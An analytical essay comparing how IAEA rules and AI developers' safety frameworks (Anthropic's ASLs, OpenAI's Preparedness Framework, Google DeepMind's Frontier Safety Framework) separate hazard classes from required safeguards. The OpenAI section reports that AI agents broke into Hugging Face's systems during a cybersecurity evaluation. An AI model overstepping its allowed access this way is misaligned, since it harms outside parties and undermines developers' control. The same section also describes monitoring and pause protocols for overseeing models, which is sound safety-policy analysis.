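| 3 | 1 to 10 | Gauge for oil wells | C |
| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Bone densitometer | None; general radiation-safety rules |
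| 5 | Below 0.01 | Check source for a medical scanner | None; general radiation-safety rules |

The levels set required results without specifying equipment. At level A, the operator must immediately detect any attempt to remove the material, including by an insider, and must have a response strong enough to stop it. At level B, the operator must detect an attempt and start a response at once. At level C, the operator need only detect that someone has removed the material and then take appropriate action. A common principle is that barriers after the alarm should delay a thief for longer than it takes staff to check the alarm and responders to arrive.

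A regulator can prescribe a fixed list of measures to meet these goals or let each operator design its own. The IAEA considers a list simpler to implement, but warns that an operator could comply with every item and still leave its material vulnerable to a particular threat.

The IAEA gives regulators many reasons to depart from the default mapping. Some concern how a source is used, since a portable device that travels in a van is easier to steal than an irradiator inside a hospital. Others concern its surroundings, since a source in a crowded city may need a higher level than the same source elsewhere. An increase in the threat can also justify a higher level, even if the material and its use have not changed. Microbes do not act deliberately, so biosafety assessments of ordinary laboratory work have no close equivalent to this last adjustment.

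Other factors favour a lower control level. Isotopes with short half-lives may decay before a thief can use them. Waste in a concrete block is hard to move and disperse. Depleted uranium is so weakly radioactive that 37 gigabecquerels of it, a modest activity, weighs about 2,000 kilograms.

The category is also a less pure measure of hazard than the division by D suggests. The IAEA uses the ratio for an initial ranking and then considers the shielding, the circumstances of use and the history of accidents, a step it describes as "necessarily subjective". The smallest blood irradiator on its list has a ratio of 370, which would put it in Category 2, but the IAEA recommends Category 1 for all blood irradiators. It also recommends Category 1 for a plutonium-powered electric generator with a ratio of only 17. Shielding is a control, so a control affects the hazard class, much as vaccines affect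 a pathogen's risk group. Regulators also risk counting the same fact twice. They may raise a source's category because it is portable, and the 2019 guidance then lists portability as grounds for adjusting the security level.

A source's category can change as it decays. A cobalt-60 source that starts at 56 terabecquerels has a ratio of 56 ÷ 0.03 = 1,867, which puts it in Category 1. After about 15 years it has decayed to 7 terabecquerels, and its ratio of 233 would put it in Category 2. The IAEA lets regulators either update the category as the source decays or keep the original one, provided their regulations make the choice clear.

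Storage matters as well. If breaking through one barrier, such as a locked door, would give access to several sources, the IAEA adds up their ratios. Its example is a hospital storeroom:

- 100 radium-226 sources of 0.001 terabecquerels each: 0.1 ÷ 0.04 = 2.5
- 30 caesium-137 sources of 0.02 terabecquerels each: 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6
- 10 iridium-192 sources of 0.22 terabecquerels each: 2.2 ÷ 0.08 = 27.5

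The hazard class here covers all the sources a thief could reach through one door. Their ratios total 36, so the room is in Category 2 and needs security level B by default. On their own, the radium and caesium sources would each have a ratio below 1 and fall in Category 4, where no security level applies.

Both scales leave out some of the effects people fear from a stolen source. D reflects severe injuries from radiation. The IAEA excluded the cost of cleaning up a contaminated area from the categories because it varies from country to country, and its security guidance leaves out mass panic and loss of confidence in the industry. The guidance does allow a state to consider such effects when deciding how much risk to accept.

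### Categories of nuclear material

Plutonium and enriched uranium pose an additional danger, which is that someone could make a nuclear bomb from them. Enrichment is the process of raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that makes uranium usable for this purpose. The usual categories come from IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110*, part of the American nuclear regulator's export and import rules, reproduces them, and so does the Government of Canada's *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2025). For material that has not been in a reactor, or that gives off little radiation, they are as follows:

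| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | 500 g to 2 kg | 15 g to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | 1 kg to 5 kg | 15 g to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | 1 kg to 10 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

Category I calls for the strictest protection against theft. The element, isotope, enrichment and mass determine the category, regardless of how the owner uses the material. People in the field therefore use one term, such as "Category I", for both the material and the protection it needs. This double use causes little trouble, unlike that of "BSL-3", because the category of the material nearly always determines the protection.

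To categorize mixed stocks under its domestic rules, the NRC adds the grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium to 2.5 times the grams of uranium-233 and plutonium. A total of 5 kilograms or more is Category I. For example, 3 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 1 kilogram of plutonium are each in Category II separately, but a vault holding both is in Category I because the total is 3 + (2.5 × 1) = 5.5 kilograms. The weight of 2.5 is the ratio between the two Category I thresholds, 5 kilograms and 2 kilograms. The NRC uses a weight of 2 for Category II, where the thresholds are 1 kilogram and 500 grams. The method is similar to adding up ratios in the hospital storeroom, except that the thresholds are for making a bomb rather than causing an injury.

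The table has a few exceptions. Fuel that was in Category I or II before it went into a reactor may drop one category while it gives off more than 1 gray per hour at a distance of one metre. That dose rate would badly injure a thief within hours, so the radiation helps protect the fuel from theft. As the fuel ages, the dose rate falls below this threshold and the fuel returns to its original category. Plutonium that is more than 80 percent plutonium-238 is exempt altogether, probably because it produces too much heat to be practical in a weapon.

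The category also does not settle every detail of the protection, because the IAEA's recommendations do not bind its member states. *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025), from the American nuclear security non-profit NTI, reports that many national regulators follow the spirit of the recommendations but not necessarily their exact wording. This is particularly common in advanced nuclear states, some of which set goals and let the operator choose the measures. Two Category I sites in different countries may therefore be protected in quite different ways.

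Each category also refers to one kind of harm. A fuel assembly for a common type of power reactor contains about 26 kilograms of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 4 percent, which puts it in Category III as nuclear material. When the IAEA assesses the same assembly as a radioactive source that someone might use to injure people, the ratio of activity to D is effectively zero, so the assembly gets no security level on that basis.

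### When a fixed mapping is enough

The four rules use different facts about the work:

| Rule | Measure of hazard | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Control banding for chemicals | Hazard group from the label | Amount, dustiness or volatility, time spent on the task |
| Laboratories for unsealed isotopes | Radiotoxicity and activity | Type of operation |
| Security of radioactive sources | Activity divided by D | Portability, location, ease of handling, current threat |
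| Protection of nuclear material | Element, isotope, enrichment and mass | Almost none; an allowance for highly radioactive fuel |

In this table, quantity is part of the use for chemicals and part of the hazard for nuclear material. A worker's exposure to a chemical depends on how much of it the task involves, whereas a bomb requires a minimum mass of nuclear material. Neither treatment fits pathogens very well. A larger culture exposes a laboratory worker to more of the pathogen, but someone who steals a small vial can grow as much as they like.

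A fixed mapping from hazard class to control level works for nuclear material mostly because one harm dominates and the owner's activities hardly affect its severity. Two kilograms of stolen plutonium are equally useful to a bomb-maker whether the owner was storing or machining them. Theft of an AI model's weights is similar, since the thief gets the same file whatever the developer was using it for. Harm caused by authorized users of the model is different because it depends on who they are and what they are doing.

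The hazard also has to be measurable before anyone knows how the material will be used. Two inspectors with good instruments should agree on the mass and enrichment of a piece of uranium, but they could well disagree about how much aerosol a new laboratory procedure will produce. If the class depended on such a judgement, then under a fixed mapping from class to controls, people would just argue about the class instead of the controls. The special treatment of blood irradiators suggests that this already happens to some extent with radioactive sources.

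A fixed mapping also adds expense, because it has to be strict enough for the most dangerous use and so over-protects all the others. That is tolerable for plutonium, which few organizations hold and which could destroy a city, but it would be hard to justify for chemicals. If HSE gave every Group C substance the controls that tonnes of crystals need, a laboratory would have to call in a specialist to weigh out a few grams. If it chose the controls for a few grams instead, factory workers would be handling tonnes with only general ventilation.

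Even where these conditions fail, a lack of knowledge can justify a fixed mapping from hazard class to control level. Some uses of a Group E chemical put more of it into the air than others, but nobody knows what exposure would be low enough to be safe, so the controls cannot safely be relaxed for the uses that release less. This justification weakens as knowledge improves, as it has for Cedar virus, the milder relative of Nipah.

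Radioactive sources meet the conditions only partly. Theft is the main concern and activity is easy to measure, but a source in a van is easier to steal than one in a hospital basement. The IAEA sets default security levels and lists reasons for adjusting them, which suits this situation fairly well. An operator with an ordinary source can look up its security level in a table, and the regulator can focus on unusual sources.

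## What the label "AI Safety Level" has referred to

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) originally had two uses, like "Category I" for nuclear material. In 2023, "ASL-3" could describe either a dangerous model or the safeguards for one. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy has used the term only for safeguards, but people still speak of "ASL-3 models", which can mean at least four things. The distinction between a model and its safeguards first mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards without having found that the model needed them.

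### Version 1.0: capabilities and safeguards in one row

Anthropic (2023) introduced the levels in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. It described them as "modeled loosely" on American biosafety levels. Biosafety levels classify only working conditions, but Anthropic's summary table put a model's dangerous capabilities in the same row as the measures they required. In shortened form:

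| Level | Dangerous capabilities | Measures for storing the weights | Measures for using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Clearly none, as in a system that only plays chess | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs, such as weapons information too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Good practice at the time, such as refusals and a usage policy |
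| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or a low level of autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat; tests for signs of ASL-4 | Automated detection of misuse; intensive testing by experts |

In the notation used for pathogens, each row pairs a value of H with its R. W appears only in the distinction between storing a model and using it. A biosafety manual laid out this way would list Ebola virus and positive-pressure suits together under "4", and it could not show that work with HIV ranges from BSL-2 to BSL-3.

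Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic used the label in both senses. In consecutive items in a list of its commitments, it described ASL-2 as "the security and safety measures" for current models and ASL-3 as "a set of dangerous capabilities" along with the measures for them.

Anthropic addressed the label's double meaning in a footnote. It intended the term to "primarily refer to a specific set of safety measures", as a biosafety level does, but found it "colloquially useful" to call a model ASL-3 if the model's capabilities merited ASL-3 measures. The sentence the footnote annotates defines ASL-2 as a kind of model, and the main text mostly follows the colloquial use. For example, Anthropic classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2, and promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained "ASL-3 models".

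The document also gave two definitions of an ASL-3 model. The footnote defined it as a model whose capabilities called for ASL-3 measures. The main text defined it as a model that substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, or both. Anthropic measured those early signs as success on half of a set of test tasks. The two definitions agreed only as long as Anthropic believed these abilities called for ASL-3 measures.

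In another footnote, Anthropic defined the levels by risk relative to a baseline, so it could later move an unchanged model from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved. Similarly, rabies is in RG2 because a vaccine exists. Anthropic excluded other companies' models from the baseline, because otherwise each company could have used the others' dangerous models to excuse its own.

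### Version 2.0: safeguards only

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 15 October 2024. According to the changelog in version 2.2 (2025), "ASL" had referred to both models and safeguards, but version 2.0 limited it to "groups of technical and operational safeguards". Anthropic made the change to match safeguards to specific capabilities "rather than broad model categories".

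The new policy had separate terms for what the old table had combined. A Capability Threshold is a cutoff on H. The Required Safeguards for that threshold are R, and Anthropic expresses them as an ASL Standard for deployment, security or both. The policy also split the documentation into a Capability Report, with evidence that a model is far enough below the thresholds, and a Safeguards Report, with evidence that the controls meet the standard.

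Under version 1.0, any ASL-3 model needed both ASL-3 security and ASL-3 deployment safeguards. Separate terms allowed Anthropic to require one without the other. For example, a model that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic needs ASL-3 security and a written argument that the company has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals, but it does not automatically need ASL-3 deployment safeguards.

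The separation also let Anthropic change the requirement for the same capability. In version 2.0, a model's ability to copy itself and survive became a "checkpoint" that led to more testing, because Anthropic no longer believed that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, required ASL-3 safeguards. So a model that passed half of the original tasks would have been an ASL-3 model in September 2024 but would not have needed ASL-3 safeguards a month later.

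Some of the old usage survived. In its post announcing version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that the levels begin at "ASL-1 for models that have very basic capabilities". This could mean the standard suited to such models, as in the new definition, or just as easily a class of models. A commenter under a forum copy of the post wrote that the first policy had "categorized" models as ASL-3 if they could do the precursors of self-replication, and asked why that ability should no longer count. In the new terms, the question is whether self-replication calls for ASL-3 safeguards. The commenter's worry still makes sense in those terms, because Anthropic had replaced the old trigger with automated AI research, which the commenter considered far more dangerous.

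A capability threshold and the security standard it requires can also have different numbers, as can a risk group and the biosafety level used for it. Anthropic's threshold for automating an entry-level researcher is called AI R&D-4, but it requires the ASL-3 security standard. In version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It therefore dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had developed models at the level below. The changelog entry still called those models "ASL-N models", although the term had stopped referring to models five months earlier.

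### Version 3.0: the safeguards already in place

The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and reduced the term's role further. Anthropic explains in an appendix that it still uses ASLs for the safeguards it maintains on existing models, but has stopped using them for the safeguards that future capabilities will need, because it found a specific list of controls "overly rigid". Instead, a developer whose model reaches a threshold should be able to make a strong argument that the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The thresholds now have descriptive names without numbers, such as "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production".

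WHO dropped its numbered biosafety levels partly for similar reasons, because it wanted laboratories to choose measures suited to their own work. The drawback is similar too. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

"ASL-3" is now almost a proper name for the protections that Anthropic built in 2025. The company promises to "maintain or improve on" them for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. For models that could help expert teams make new kinds of weapon, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover more uses. The term therefore refers mainly to A, although it also serves as a minimum for R.

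Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". Anthropic describes this residual risk in words and does not give it an ASL number.

Version 3.1 followed on 2 April, version 3.2 on 29 April and version 3.3 on 26 May (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It still refers to "ASL-3 protections" and still has an appendix of notes on ASLs.

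### Four meanings of "this model is ASL-3"

Someone who calls a model ASL-3 could mean any of these:

1. It has the capability. The model can do what the threshold describes, whatever controls surround it.
2. It needs the safeguards. The policy, or good sense, calls for ASL-3 controls on it.
3. It has the safeguards. ASL-3 controls are in place and working.
4. Its residual risk is of that grade. Even with its controls, the model is more dangerous than an ASL-2 model.

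The first three meanings correspond to H, R and A. Anthropic has never defined the levels in the fourth sense, though it is easy to assume because a 3 after a 2 looks like a danger rating. If the policy works, the fourth meaning is false. Anthropic chose the Required Safeguards for each threshold to bring the risk down to "acceptable levels", so a capable model with ASL-3 safeguards should leave people no worse off than a weaker one with ASL-2 safeguards.

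The table gives some cases in which the meanings disagree:

| Case | Has the capability | Needs the safeguards | Has the safeguards | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer discovers that a model it released under ASL-2 safeguards is past the threshold | Yes | Yes | No | High until the developer acts |
| The developer adds ASL-3 safeguards, and they work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low |
| A thief copies the weights and runs them elsewhere | Yes | Yes | No | High |
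| Medicine advances until the weapons the model could help with are no longer a serious threat | Yes | No | Yes, until the developer removes them | Low |
| A developer tries out ASL-3 safeguards on a weaker model | No | No | Yes | Low |

All but the last of these could involve the same weights. The stolen copy is the starkest case, because the developer could truthfully report that it keeps the model under ASL-3 safeguards while an identical model runs without any.

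Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately, it would use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If that was not possible either, it would replace the deployed model with a weaker one, or delete the model's weights if the missing safeguards were for security.

Part of the last case has happened. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, on its new ASL-3 classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the classifiers were guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the company had already judged not to need ASL-3 protection.

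The second meaning can also change for reasons unrelated to the model or to medicine. In version 2.2, Anthropic kept the option of lowering its Required Safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent measures, on the grounds that its own model would then add little to the total risk. A model could therefore stop needing ASL-3 safeguards because another company had failed to adopt equivalent ones. This is in tension with version 1.0, in which Anthropic had refused to let other companies' models affect the level of its own.

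### The launch of Claude Opus 4

*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic announced the safeguards on 22 May 2025. Until then, Anthropic had released every model under the ASL-2 Standard.

The relevant threshold, called CBRN-3, was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The previous model, Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below this threshold not to need the stronger safeguards, but it had improved on some of the tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to apply those safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they were required and expected to need practice running them.

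Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. These results did not show that the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards and was still evaluating the question, which takes longer as models get closer to a threshold. It did rule out the need for ASL-4. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, improved less and stayed well short of the threshold.

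On the day of the launch, nobody knew whether the label was true in the first sense. It was true in the third sense by Anthropic's own account, but with limits. The classifiers that blocked dangerous answers in real time covered only biological weapons at first, and Anthropic had changed the standard eight days earlier, narrowing the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop.

The second meaning is harder to settle, because "needs" can refer to the facts or to the rule. Nobody knew whether ASL-2 safeguards would in fact have been enough. The rule in version 2.2 could require stronger safeguards even for a model that had not crossed a threshold. If Anthropic finished its tests and could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. HSE is similarly cautious about unlisted human viruses.

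Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the post that accompanied the launch, does not make clear whether the policy already required ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4. Anthropic writes there that it is "required" to apply the higher standard if it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. But it also describes its decision about Opus 4 as proactive, and as something the policy "allows". Both can be true if the evaluation was unfinished and the company acted before the policy required it to.

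Anthropic added that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. Removing them would have changed the model's label from "ASL-3" to "ASL-2" in the third sense and made the model slightly easier to misuse. Anyone who took the label as a danger rating would have thought the model had become safer.

### How other people have used the term

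Press coverage of the launch used the label in different ways. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries—And Triggers a New AI Safety Level* (2025) reported that Anthropic had "escalated" the model to its highest safety level yet, and called ASL-3 a "classification" that introduces stringent safeguards. It thus applied the level to the model, as people do when they call Ebola "a BSL-4 virus", but also described it as a set of controls. Crouse described ASL-3 as a set of deployment and security standards. RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* (2025) called it a "safety protocol" and reported that nobody had yet shown that Opus 4 needed it.

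Commentators who follow AI policy closely tend to use the term for safeguards. The blogger thezvi wrote of "ASL-3 mitigations" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. An article on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, described Opus 4 as the first Anthropic model to trigger the company's ASL-3 protections. But the article also said that the results of capability tests "determine the risk level of the model". Those tests measure what a model can do. Risk also depends on the safeguards and on who is using the model, so the article was describing a hazard class as a risk level.

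The old usage is easiest to find in Anthropic's own report on the launch. Anthropic had defined the term as a set of safeguards seven months earlier, and in the report it mostly used "ASL-3" for the standards, as its policy required. But it also wrote of the "ASL-3 capabilities threshold", "ASL-3 threats" and the security needed to protect "ASL-3 models". It is understandable that reporters also called models ASL-3, since Anthropic's own staff did so.

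### Whether the shorthand does any harm

The best defence of the phrase "ASL-3 model" is that it is useful, as the 2023 footnote says. If every model past the threshold needs and gets ASL-3 safeguards, and no other model does, then the first three meanings apply to the same models, and a speaker doesn't need to say which one is intended. "Category I" works this way for plutonium. Saying "a model that has crossed the CBRN-3 threshold and operates under the ASL-3 Standard" every time would be tedious.

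From September 2023 to May 2025, Anthropic judged all its models to be below the thresholds and kept them under ASL-2 safeguards, so "ASL-2 model" was true in every sense. But this period is a weak test of the shorthand because only one level was in use. When Anthropic first applied a higher level, to Opus 4, it did not yet know whether the model had crossed the threshold.

This will probably happen again. Anthropic's tests are too imprecise to show when a model crosses a threshold, whereas an inspector can weigh nuclear material. Version 2.2 anticipated "a substantial period" in which the company could neither find a model dangerous nor rule it out. A careful developer will apply the safeguards early in that period. The safeguards on a model will therefore tend not to show whether it has crossed the threshold when it is close to doing so, which is when the public most wants to know.

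Actual damage from the loose usage is hard to find. Techzim's readers learned from the same article that Anthropic could not "clearly rule out" the danger, which is roughly what they needed to know. The greater risk is that people will draw opposite conclusions from the same label. A higher level suggests a more dangerous model if it is read as a hazard class, but a more careful developer if it is read as a set of safeguards. Someone comparing a model under ASL-2 safeguards with one under ASL-3 safeguards could therefore pick either as the safer choice, and could not determine which was safer from the number alone.

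A label that sounds like a verdict on a model gives its developer a reason to delay stronger safeguards. If adopting them leads to headlines about a "level 3" model, a company may prefer to wait until it is certain it needs them. Anthropic did not wait for certainty with Opus 4, but a company less interested in being known for caution might.

The ambiguity matters most when a promise depends on the label. Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 tests before training "ASL-3 models". That phrase alone could have meant that the tests were due when a model showed the capability, or when the company decided to apply the safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic specified in brackets that the trigger was the result of its ASL-3 evaluations. Without the brackets, the company and its critics could have disagreed in good faith about whether it had kept the promise. Anthropic had dropped the promise by the time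 it released Opus 4.

The shorthand is therefore acceptable in conversation about a model that has clearly crossed a threshold and has the matching safeguards, but it is a poor choice for a commitment, a headline or a comparison between models. It is more exact to say that a model is "past the CBRN-3 threshold" or "under ASL-3 safeguards". In May 2025, only the second was known to be true of Opus 4.

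## How other AI developers' frameworks divide capabilities from safeguards

Most large AI developers now use separate terms for a model's capabilities and its safeguards, as Anthropic has since October 2024. Few commit in advance to particular safeguards for a particular capability. When they do, they usually commit more firmly to protecting the model's weights from theft than to controlling how people use the model.

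METR, a research non-profit, proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve developers have published one. OpenAI has tried two quite different designs.

### OpenAI's scores before and after mitigation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act or improve itself without human help. OpenAI planned to grade each model twice in every category, as low, medium, high or critical. The "pre-mitigation" score was for the model without safeguards, including versions that OpenAI had trained for the misuse in question. The "post-mitigation" score was for the model with safeguards.

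The two scores had different consequences:

| Score in any category | Consequence |
|---|---|
| High or critical before mitigation | OpenAI strengthens security against theft of the weights |
| High or critical after mitigation | OpenAI does not deploy the model |
| Critical after mitigation | OpenAI also stops developing the model, except to make it safer |

In the notation used for pathogens, the first score is H and the second is residual risk. The required safeguards, R, have no scale of their own, because they are whatever brings the second score down to medium. HSE's control banding for chemicals works similarly, with an employer moving to stricter controls until the predicted exposure is low enough. Basing security on the first score also makes sense, because anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards.

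OpenAI's plan for measuring the second score, after mitigation, was weak. It called both scores "risk" but defined the grades almost entirely by ability. For example, a model was "low" for weapons if its information was about as useful as a textbook's or a search engine's. OpenAI planned to run the same tests before and after mitigation. In its sample scorecard, persuasion fell from medium to low because the safeguards made the model about as persuasive as a low-quality article.

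A safeguard could therefore improve the score only by making the model seem less capable. Training a model to refuse requests does this. Restricting access to trusted users, which OpenAI listed as a potentially effective mitigation, greatly reduces the risk but leaves the score unchanged, because a vetted virologist may still get exactly the answers a terrorist would want. Banning users after suspicious requests doesn't change the score either. Similarly, a laboratory couldn't assess a ventilated cabinet by checking whether the virus inside had become less deadly.

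OpenAI came to a similar view. In the change log for the next version of its framework, it called re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and said that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability.

### OpenAI's capability thresholds and safeguards reports

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* grades only capabilities. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" grades because they had played no part in its decisions. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability opens an unprecedented route to such harm.

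The consequences depend on the kind of capability as well as the grade:

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Cybersecurity | As above, plus safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal use | The same |
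| AI self-improvement | Security controls | The same |

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated High only for self-improvement needs better security but no new safeguards against misuse. Anthropic makes the same distinction for a model that can do an entry-level researcher's work.

OpenAI also split its documentation into two reports, and acknowledges in a footnote that this parallels Anthropic's policy. The Capabilities Report covers the test results, which come from a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. The Safeguards Report covers the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and the residual risk, which OpenAI no longer grades. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the chief executive or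 a delegate makes the final decision.

Under the new design, vetting and monitoring can count as safeguards. OpenAI lists three claims that a Safeguards Report might include about malicious users: they cannot get dangerous help from the model, monitors will catch them in time, or they will never gain access. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, such as the results of expert attacks on the model or how long staff take to deal with a known weakness.

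OpenAI may also need new reports for the same model if it decides to release the weights or let customers train the model further. It may lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

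The terms still partly overlap. "High" is a grade of capability, but OpenAI also requires security controls and safeguards "meeting High standard". OpenAI usually includes the noun after "High", but people who shorten the terms to "a High model" and "High safeguards" will create the same ambiguity that "ASL-3" did in 2023.

OpenAI has since added a third set of terms. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law, but it kept the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the foundation of its own approach. The new document sets three "risk tiers" for each of several dangers. For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 repeats the Preparedness Framework's High capability threshold almost word for word, and Tier 3 closely follows the Critical one. The same ability is therefore called a High capability in one document and a Tier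 2 risk in the other.

The two documents also set different thresholds for harm. The tiers cover risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the other document's threshold is thousands of deaths. Yet their capability cutoffs are nearly identical, which suggests that OpenAI did not calculate them from the size of the harm.

### What changed after the summer of 2026

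In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that a separate model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise its framework. The press took this to be a substantial change, as in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the existing framework, before giving customers access in stages. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version since.

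OpenAI has instead announced new requirements in individual posts, and some of these are more exact than anything in the framework. The August post sets a monitoring requirement for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such training and all evaluations in which a model "of Sol capability or higher" uses tools. (Sol is an earlier OpenAI model.) For Astra, it monitors every use with tools. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20 percent of what it uses to run the monitored models.

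This gives a capability cutoff, a description of the work and a control with a measurable standard. Using a named model as the cutoff is a bit crude, since two models can be equally strong overall but differ in cybersecurity skill. But an employee can apply it without consulting colleagues.

Compliance with the rule for Critical models is much harder to check. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August it let some of Astra's training and testing continue under its strictest security requirements and kept a significant number of other workloads paused. Outsiders could not tell whether those requirements met the Critical standard, because the framework had never defined it. The September post has a section on the safeguards required for critical capabilities, so OpenAI seems to have set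 the standard for Astra around the time it needed to apply it.

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states the company's general approach most clearly. OpenAI reviews a model at three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and asks at each whether the combined protections are sufficient for "the model's capabilities and access". This is close to R = f(H, W) in words. During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's behavior, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and the model has no live internet access. The model's own alignment matters more once people use it for practical work.

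### Google DeepMind's separate steps

Google DeepMind separated capabilities from safeguards in its first framework, in May 2024. The summary in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists four areas in which the company set Critical Capability Levels: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google DeepMind also set out one scale of security measures and another of deployment measures, but had not yet decided which measures each capability level required.

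Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in February 2025, with a recommended security level for each capability level. Version 3.0 came out in September 2025, and the latest version the company lists is 3.1, from 17 April 2026. Under version 3.1 (2026), the company first assesses a model's "inherent risk", the danger it would pose without safeguards, judged by its capabilities. The company then applies mitigations, assesses the residual risk, and decides whether to accept it.

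For security, the link between capability and safeguard is a table:

| Critical Capability Level | Recommended security level |
|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 | 2+ |
| Machine-learning research acceleration level 1 | 3 |
| Machine-learning research automation level 1 | 4 |

All five capability levels are labelled "level 1", but none is paired with security level 1. This makes the table slightly harder to remember, but readers are unlikely to assume that the two numbers match, as readers of WHO's old laboratory manuals assumed that risk groups matched biosafety levels.

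The recommended security also depends on the drawbacks of stricter security. Google DeepMind accepts that powerful states might want to steal a model that is good at cyberattacks. It still recommends only level 2+, because it expects defenders to adapt and thinks higher security would probably hold back innovation too much to be worthwhile. So R reflects more than how bad the hazard is. HSE made a comparable concession when it eased the controls for very short tasks with chemicals.

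Google DeepMind's framework no longer has a scale for deployment safeguards. The company develops safeguards for a given model, tests them and writes a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body then approves or rejects the deployment. It can consider how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse such models, and whether similar models are already available with weaker safeguards. Version 3.1 adds Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm, which call for a lighter version of this process.

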